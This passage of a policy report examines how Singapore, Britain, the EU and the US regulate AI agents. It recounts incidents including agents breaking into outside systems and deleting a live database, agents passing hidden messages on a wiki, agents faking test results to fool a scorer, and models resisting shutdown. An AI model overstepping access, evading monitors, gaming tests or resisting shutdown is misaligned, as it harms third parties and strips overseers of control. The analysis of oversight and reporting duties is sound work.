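- **Accountability:** several agents each contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, and scattered logs hide which of them caused a mistake.

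The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether simpler automation would do. Credentials should expire when the job is finished. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and deleting critical records should always need it. Agents should be unable to alter their logs. This looks like good advice after the Hugging Face intrusion, where some agents showed interest in changing the records of their actions.

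IMDA accepts riskier uses than ASD does, if the controls match the risk. One of its case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, and secure hardware blocks any transfer above a ceiling that a manager sets each month. A company following ASD's advice would probably not give an agent this job.

ASD's rule is simpler and safer, but "low-risk" is hard to judge in advance. Booking a gym class, for example, seems harmless. In its comments on the gym-booking case, ASD advised individuals to review and approve what their agents do, particularly when an agent deals with outside services or other users. This advice is a useful addition because it prompts people to consider who else the task might affect.

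### The British position

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, a British regulator said it was "monitoring developments closely". A Reuters report republished by WDEZ identifies the regulator as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents* said the statement showed that the regulator was paying attention, not that it was taking action. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out regulation, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

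Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can demand information, order an organisation to change how it handles personal data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can use these powers only where personal data is involved. Customers' bookings are personal data, so the ICO could investigate a British company whose agent deleted them. If an agent copied only program code from a stranger's server, the ICO might have no role.

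In October, the ICO contacted several developers about reports of agents evading safeguards, and its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO also asked for evidence on agents by 20 November. The themes include security, logging and who counts as the controller, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it carries most of the legal duties.

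Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, advises businesses that they are responsible, and that the company that built the tool mostly is not. Deployers would be wise to assume this, although the ICO's question suggests that it is not settled for every arrangement. The evidence will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts generally have to take the ICO's statutory codes into account, so this one should carry more legal weight than Singapore's framework.

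Consumer law is clearer. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly about responsibility for Air Canada's chatbot, but the CMA's penalties are much larger. Consumer law protects a business's own customers, and would not obviously help a stranger harmed by somebody's personal AI assistant.

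Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on agents, following a report by the AI Security Institute. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* summarises its recommendations, which include sandboxes, access controls and monitoring.

### The limits of human approval

All of this guidance relies partly on people checking what agents do. In May 2026, MDDI (2026) told Singapore's parliament that organisations should require human review before agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions. But people tire of approving requests, as Claude Code's users did. A reliable agent can make this worse, because someone who has approved 200 correct requests has little reason to read the next one closely. Agents also work faster than people can review, and an agent that waits for an answer at every step saves its user much less time.

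Even an attentive reviewer can make the wrong decision. Alexey Grigorev saw his agent propose the command that deleted his course platform and thought it sounded logical. IMDA wants reviewers to have the expertise to judge a request, and notes that people who build software by describing it to an agent may lack that expertise.

One answer is to ask for approval less often. At Dayos, engineers approve repairs for about 30 of every 100 requests, and a reviewer checks a sample of the 60 simplest every two weeks. Checking the simplest ones afterwards is reasonable because the company can reverse those actions. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, lets developers run coding agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval.

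Organisations can also make approval requests easier to understand. CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. This helps only if the explanation is right. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If it had asked first, it might have described the volume as test storage, and a careful person might have approved. A safer request would include the hosting company's own record of what is on the volume.

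Tencent also lets users permanently approve some commands for a project, and asks again if a later version looks suspicious. This relies on the system detecting dangerous versions, which can be difficult because changing a few words can turn a command that downloads a web page into a request for a hosting company to delete data.

IMDA suggests monitoring the reviewers too. If they almost never reject a request, or answer very quickly, they may be approving by habit. But a low rejection rate may also mean that the agent makes few bad requests. If one request in 200 is bad, a perfect reviewer rejects only 0.5% of requests, so it takes many requests to distinguish that reviewer from one who approves everything without reading it. A more direct test is to send reviewers some requests that they ought to reject. IMDA recommends a similar test for OpenClaw, in which a company attempts forbidden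 actions before deployment to check that its safeguards work. Repeating such tests during normal use would show whether reviewers were still paying attention.

IMDA advises blocking an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. Under that approach, the agent that committed Sebastian Heyneman to a sponsorship overnight would have had to wait until he woke up.

### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

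In August 2026, Cai Yinzhou, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked what standard of care (the level of caution the law expects) applies to organisations whose agents act without human review of each decision. He also asked whether the government would make any requirements mandatory for high-consequence uses. MDDI (2026) replied that organisations should have clear oversight roles, meaningful human accountability, and controls that match the system's risks and autonomy. It did not say whether an organisation that ignored this advice would be legally at fault.

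On mandatory rules, the ministry referred him to a July reply, in which MDDI (2026) wrote that the need for regulation depends on how people use a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures are effective. Another member, Sylvia Lim, had asked in May what would cause the government to make the framework enforceable in high-risk sectors, but the ministry did not name a trigger.

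The best argument for voluntary guidance is that agents and their safeguards are still changing. IMDA revised its framework within four months, which would be fast for legislation. A detailed law could also have made a weak safeguard compulsory, such as having a person approve every command. The ministry adds that guidelines give regulators experience before they decide on rules. Singapore's financial regulator has already consulted on guidelines for managing AI risks.

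The ministry also argues that existing laws address many AI risks, but its examples barely cover harm without misuse. One law helps the police disrupt scams that use AI, which are misuse. Another will require fair employment practices, and neither law would help someone whose booking an agent had deleted.

Voluntary guidance works best when the organisation that ignores it also bears the loss. PocketOS had every reason to protect its own database but did not know where the danger lay, and good advice could have helped with that. A deployer has much less reason to pay for controls that protect strangers, who cannot choose which deployers' agents affect them. The case for binding rules is therefore strongest where an agent can act on other people's accounts, bookings or systems.

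Such rules don't have to prescribe a particular technology. British consumer law requires businesses to treat customers fairly, and the CMA's guidance suggests how to do this with agents. A similar law could require deployers to take reasonable care that their agents do not harm third parties, and leave the methods to guidance that regulators can update. Small companies might struggle to know what counts as reasonable until regulators or courts have decided some cases.

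Some narrower duties would be easier to follow, such as keeping logs that the agent cannot alter and telling affected people when the deployer discovers harm. Hugging Face's chief executive has called for mandatory reporting of attacks by agents.

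## The European Union's AI Act applied to agents

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it was not written with agents in mind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, before agents were in wide use, and it entered into force in August 2024. It applies to companies that supply AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based.

### How the Act reaches agents

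The European Commission holds that AI agents fit two existing definitions in the AI Act and so need no category of their own. According to its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will usually be an "AI system", roughly software that works with some autonomy and produces outputs that can affect its surroundings. It will also usually contain a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Act has separate rules for systems and models, and a single agent can be subject to both.

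The rules for systems depend mainly on what a system is for:

- **Prohibited practices** include harmful manipulation. A customer-retention agent that learns to make people feel guilty could come close to this, and the Commission warns that developers may have to design safeguards against it.
- **High-risk systems** are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems intended for one of eight sensitive areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible.
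- **Transparency rules** have applied since 2 August 2026. A chatbot, for example, must tell people that they are not talking to a human.
- **All other systems** carry no such obligations. The European Commission cites an estimate from the time of the proposal that this group would make up 85% of systems.

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

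A general-purpose agent is hard to classify this way because its owner can use it for almost anything. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the Commission published in May. Under these guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials suggest such uses are feasible. A company that repurposes an ordinary agent to rank job applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

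The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could affect public safety or the EU market on a large scale. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards this classification. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against security threats and report serious incidents.

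A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Providers that follow it must assess the risks of cyberattacks and of losing control of a model, and must test models with the kinds of tools an agent would have. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

### What counts as a serious incident

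Article 3(49) of the Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

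Harm doesn't have to be intended to count as a serious incident, so an authorised agent can cause one without misuse. But the law firm notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined, which businesses have criticised.

Two separate duties to report use this concept. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems and Article 55 to models with systemic risk.

| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
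|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| Who receives the report | National market surveillance authorities | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days in most cases, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice allows 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
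| When it applies | In practice, probably from December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The European Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so it can have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems begin to apply.

The deadlines start when a provider learns of the incident, and the provider must report once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident. A provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later, according to Taylor Wessing's (2025) summary of the Commission's draft guidance. OpenAI delayed its report on the Medicare portal because it wanted more facts first, and a rule like this would have removed that reason.

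### Whether the PocketOS deletion would be reportable

If PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its live database, had been a European company and all of these rules had been in force, the deletion would probably still not have been reportable.

A coding agent that maintains software for car rental firms is not a safety component and is not intended for any of the eight sensitive areas, so it is probably not a high-risk system, and Article 73 would not apply to its provider.

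Even if the agent were high-risk, the harm might not be serious enough. Under the draft guidance, it matters how significant the damaged property was and whether the damage was permanent. The bookings were very important to the rental firms, but the hosting company recovered them within about two days. It is also debatable whether a database counts as property.

Anthropic, which made the model, could have a duty under Article 55 if the model counts as posing systemic risk. It would face the same question about how serious the harm was. It also might never have heard of the deletion if PocketOS's founder had not written about it.

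The outcome could be different if a similar agent, with similar permissions, deleted job applications it was sorting. That agent would probably be high-risk, because recruitment is a sensitive use. If most of the deleted applications were from women, the provider might have to report a breach of equality law. The first agent's provider would not have to report the same mistake, even if it had the same cause.

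The Act also largely excludes private use. Soares notes an exception for people who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity", so Andrew Bird, whose assistant removed a stranger from a gym waiting list, would presumably have no duties as a deployer.

### Whether the Act covers the intrusion at Hugging Face

Lawyers and policy experts disagree about how the AI Act applies to the Hugging Face intrusion because the agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never released. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the test was internal and Article 55 applies to models already on the market.

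*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes the opposite view, that this incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents.

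The view that the Act covers the intrusion seems stronger. The exemption covers testing before release, so it should not protect a test of a model already on sale. But only about 5% of the agents ran on that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had tested the research model alone, Küsters's argument would be much harder to rebut, although the agents could have done nearly the same damage.

The agent in the Medicare portal incident ran on an internal test model, so if it had broken into a German government server instead of an Australian one, OpenAI might have had no duty under Article 55 to report it. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which could be an argument that the duty applied. However, such testing normally means deliberately trying out a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not intended its agents to enter anyone's systems.

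The exemption sensibly avoids slowing research by holding every experiment to the rules for a finished product. But it is based on the assumption that an unreleased model cannot do much harm to the public, which is no longer true once a test agent can reach the internet. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones. He wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents during testing.

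### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, so the legal dispute did not keep regulators from learning of it. Its reporting of two less harmful incidents was less clear.

In one incident, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets refer to the same Commission warning that incident reports are not a "tick-box" exercise, so at least one seems to have misunderstood what the Commission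 said about the wiki.

The other incident concerned RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report.

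This does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the definition of a serious incident requires actual harm and the wiki's takeover caused no measurable damage. An agent that escapes its restrictions but does no damage may therefore never appear in a report. Yet OpenAI's agents were already using a message board weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. To get early warnings, the EU will have to ask for reports of dangerous behaviour as well as of harm.

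### What the Commission has done since August

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it incomplete information. These fines do not compensate people harmed by an agent, who have to seek compensation under other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

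Procedural rules followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how providers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how it runs a case that may end in a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of incidents that a provider has missed or kept quiet.

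At first the Commission did not name the companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

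On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from testing the models to fines and removal from the market.

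By late November the Commission had not announced a fine or ordered either company to change anything. Three months is a short time for a case of this kind, and the Commission needs the facts before it can decide whether the testing exemption applies. But it still depends heavily on what the companies tell it, so the open letter also called for the EU to develop its own capacity to check their claims.

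Staffing may limit how quickly it can do so. Soares reported in July that the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

### The Spanish data breach

In September 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced its first report of a data breach by an AI agent acting on its own. The agent reportedly scanned files for weaknesses, logged in to a company's network, and then searched an application until it found a flaw, which it used to change personal data and access invoices (Markovic, 2026, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*).

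The AEPD calls this an attack, but nobody has publicly identified who ran the agent or established whether that person meant harm. A criminal may have sent it, or it may have overstepped while doing a legitimate task. The authority's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, said the information came from the affected organisation's own report and needed further analysis. He added that the use of a particular model did not mean its developer had designed it for malicious purposes.

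The case therefore cannot yet count as either misuse or harm without misuse. The word "attack" does not show which it is, because the intrusion at Hugging Face also looked like an attack until OpenAI traced it to its own test.

The report to the AEPD falls under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, not the AI Act. An organisation that controls personal data must notify its national authority of a breach, normally within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It does not need to know who caused the breach or why before notifying. The duty is therefore well suited to incidents in which an unknown agent enters someone else's system, because the victim usually has the first evidence.

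The GDPR could also apply if PocketOS were European. A breach under the GDPR includes the accidental loss or destruction of personal data, and car rental bookings contain names and contact details. The rental firms that use PocketOS would probably have to notify the authority, and PocketOS would have to tell the firms promptly. Such notifications are routine. The AEPD recorded 518 in June 2026, including 108 for breaches that affected the availability of data.

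The duty would not apply if an agent destroyed only program code, and it does not require whoever ran an intruding agent to report the intrusion unless they are themselves responsible for the data. An authority that receives hundreds of notifications a month may struggle to spot those involving agents, particularly if the victims cannot tell that an agent was involved. Pérez Bes himself warned against seeing a trend in a single case.

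### Whether the existing definitions are enough

The Commission says that the Act's definitions are sufficient to cover agents, although it calls its views on regulating them preliminary. Gardhouse and colleagues largely accept that agents fit the definitions, but argue that the obligations attached to those definitions suit conventional AI better than agents. They say the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role.

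PocketOS illustrates the problem with roles. Anthropic supplied the model but could not foresee which credentials an agent would find on a customer's computer. PocketOS could have found the token but knew much less than Anthropic about how the model behaved when something blocked its task. Railway, whose interface carried out the deletion, supplied no AI and so would have had no obvious duties under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act reduces such gaps by dividing responsibilities between model providers, system providers and deployers, but that agents make the remaining gaps worse.

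They also question the standards of accuracy, robustness and consistency that high-risk systems must meet. Accuracy is much harder to measure when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance than when a system labels images, because there may be no single correct answer. Measuring accuracy can also miss overstepping. The office manager's agent deleted another team's booking, but it did move the staff meeting to a larger room, so a test that checked only the result would have counted it as a success.

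Robustness is more useful because it includes how a system handles faults in its environment. PocketOS's agent encountered such a fault, a credential mismatch, and a test could check whether an agent stops at that point or looks for another way in. But Gardhouse and colleagues think making agents robust remains difficult in practice, and the robustness requirement applies only to high-risk systems.

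Enforcement is also divided between national authorities, which supervise many AI systems, and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, so a single agent may fall under both. The Commission has proposed giving the AI Office more responsibility for systems built on these models, which would help when both the model and the way a company deployed it contribute to the harm.

Both sides have a point, because a law's definitions can cover an agent even if the law imposes no useful duty on the people responsible for it. The Act's main weakness on harm without misuse is that it relies on a system's intended purpose. Like Singapore's advice to assess risk by task, this takes little account of agents that do more than they were meant to do.

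The EU could instead classify agents partly by what they can access, such as other people's accounts or the only copy of a company's records. That would cover more of the agents that can do serious damage, but also many ordinary coding and office assistants. Applying the full high-risk rules to all of them would be expensive and would probably discourage small companies from using agents. A few basic duties, such as limiting permissions and reporting serious harm, would cost much less.

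## The American response

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. By late November 2026, only individual states had passed binding rules written for frontier developers. Members of Congress had proposed several bills, and the Trump administration was relying on voluntary testing and on export law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep a way to switch off their systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

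The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. A company would then have to be able to:

- stop the model from running;
- cut off users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request to reconsider would not suspend the order.

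Companies would also have to report covered incidents to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
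- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

These incidents mostly concern a system's own behaviour. The bill deals with misuse mainly through the power to suspend accounts, including those of users who break the law or the terms of service.

The fourth category may not cover agents that overstep. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, but the bill refers to an unintended goal. An agent that oversteps is often pursuing the goal it was given by means that nobody approved. For example, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was trying to fix a problem in its assigned task. A regulator could still argue that the deletion counts, because the bill's examples include disobeying an instruction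 in a "high-stakes context". Otherwise the deletion would have to meet the $100 million threshold, and nothing published about PocketOS suggests a loss near that size.

### The incidents the sponsors cite

Reps. Lieu and Moran wrote that their kill switch bill addressed the problems caused by two recent incidents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). These were the Hugging Face intrusion and the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of an export law to shut down Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking capabilities. As written, the bill would probably not have applied to either incident.

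All four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means provoking or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test. The breach also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

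The department could reply that the test stopped being red-teaming once the agents left their sandbox, because the bill's definition requires a "controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase. The department could also point out that a few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell. Congress could settle whether the exclusion still applies after agents leave the sandbox by limiting it to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

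The secretary could not have ordered a shutdown in the Anthropic case either, because a model's ability to hack is not one of the four kinds of incident. A covered incident would have had to occur first.

Even a broader bill might not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could already stop its test, but did so only after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. A duty to report would have been more useful if it had covered the first warning signs. OpenAI's staff noticed these in late May, so with a 15-day deadline the government would have learned of them about a month before the intrusion.

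Another difficulty, according to Semafor, is that a capable model may resist being switched off by copying itself elsewhere, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. Models have already been caught trying all three. Companies therefore have good reason to test the switch, but the bill does not expressly require them to do so before an emergency. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that companies that can stop their agents will be able to sell them for riskier uses sooner.

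In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then have more influence, because House Democrats have elected him to chair their caucus from January.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

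California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

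Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

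The text of the law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), adds a fourth. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline. In the table, California's deadlines and penalty come from CalMatters (2025), and New York's come from Hochul's announcement of the law.

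| | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee | In force | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or injury may be imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching a shutdown order | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

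California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". That is a reasonable reading of the law, because the intrusion is not known to have injured anyone and did not cause catastrophic damage. The best argument against it is that some of the agents faked results in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and a regulator would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

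The PocketOS deletion would not meet the threshold either, because it injured nobody and was nowhere near catastrophic in scale. SB 53 also applies its duties to frontier model developers, so PocketOS, which deployed the agent, would have had no duty to report the deletion.

No public record shows that any company has filed an incident report under SB 53, but the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so companies may have filed some without the public knowing. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, and the first is due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, so no company has had to file a report under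 it.

### Whether SB 53 is too narrow

California's legislators narrowed their AI bill during debate, limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. It adds that the reports the law requires should give policymakers the information to improve the rules.

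The Hugging Face case weakens that last argument. Policymakers learned a great deal from the intrusion only because OpenAI chose to publish a report and let outside investigators in. Mission Local notes that those investigators could examine just 18 days of activity and had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Nobody can test Wiener's claim now, but an auditor with a legal right to see OpenAI's records would not have needed to accept such limits. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

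In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. This duty extends to unreleased models and could alert the state to weak containment, but a company that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can comply without mentioning smaller intrusions.

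### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has also turned to older laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

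In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

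OpenAI is right that the problem is not unique to it, but that is a weak defence for restarting ExploitGym so soon after agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own services. The figure of more than 80 is hard to interpret because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a company could both count as a loss of control.

The lawsuit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though the court might count them differently. A court order restricting how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more. Other states have also demanded answers about the intrusion, as part of a 15-state coalition announced in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

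### Federal testing, export controls and standards

In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it imposes no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

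If Lieu's office is right that Anthropic's models were withdrawn because of their hacking capabilities, the withdrawal mainly concerned misuse. Export controls restrict who can obtain a technology, so they do little to stop an agent from exceeding its authority after an authorised American customer deploys it.

Testing before release could address both dangers, since the government could check whether a model attacks outsiders as well as whether it can help a criminal do so. The public cannot tell whether the framework includes such tests. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Testing before release would also miss models that developers use only internally.

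Federal work on standards deals more directly with agents that overstep. NIST's request for information covers attacks and also harm caused by uncompromised models, and CISA co-wrote the Australian-led guidance on agents. Both documents are relevant to a company like PocketOS, but neither creates a legal duty.

### Federal rules and state laws

Congress is also considering whether a federal law should replace the states' rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast noted that no revised bill text had followed.

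Senate negotiators were working on their own draft AI bill in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

A single federal rule would spare companies from following up to 50 different ones, and an agent's actions cross state borders. Lieu made this argument to the industry, but he would reject a federal law that stopped states from going further. His caution makes sense while the federal rules are unfinished. If Congress had blocked state reporting laws without creating its own, even the few duties in SB 53 would have disappeared. Copying SB 53's definition of an incident into federal law would be a mistake, because it would extend the gap in California's law to the whole country.

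### Amodei's proposal and the objections

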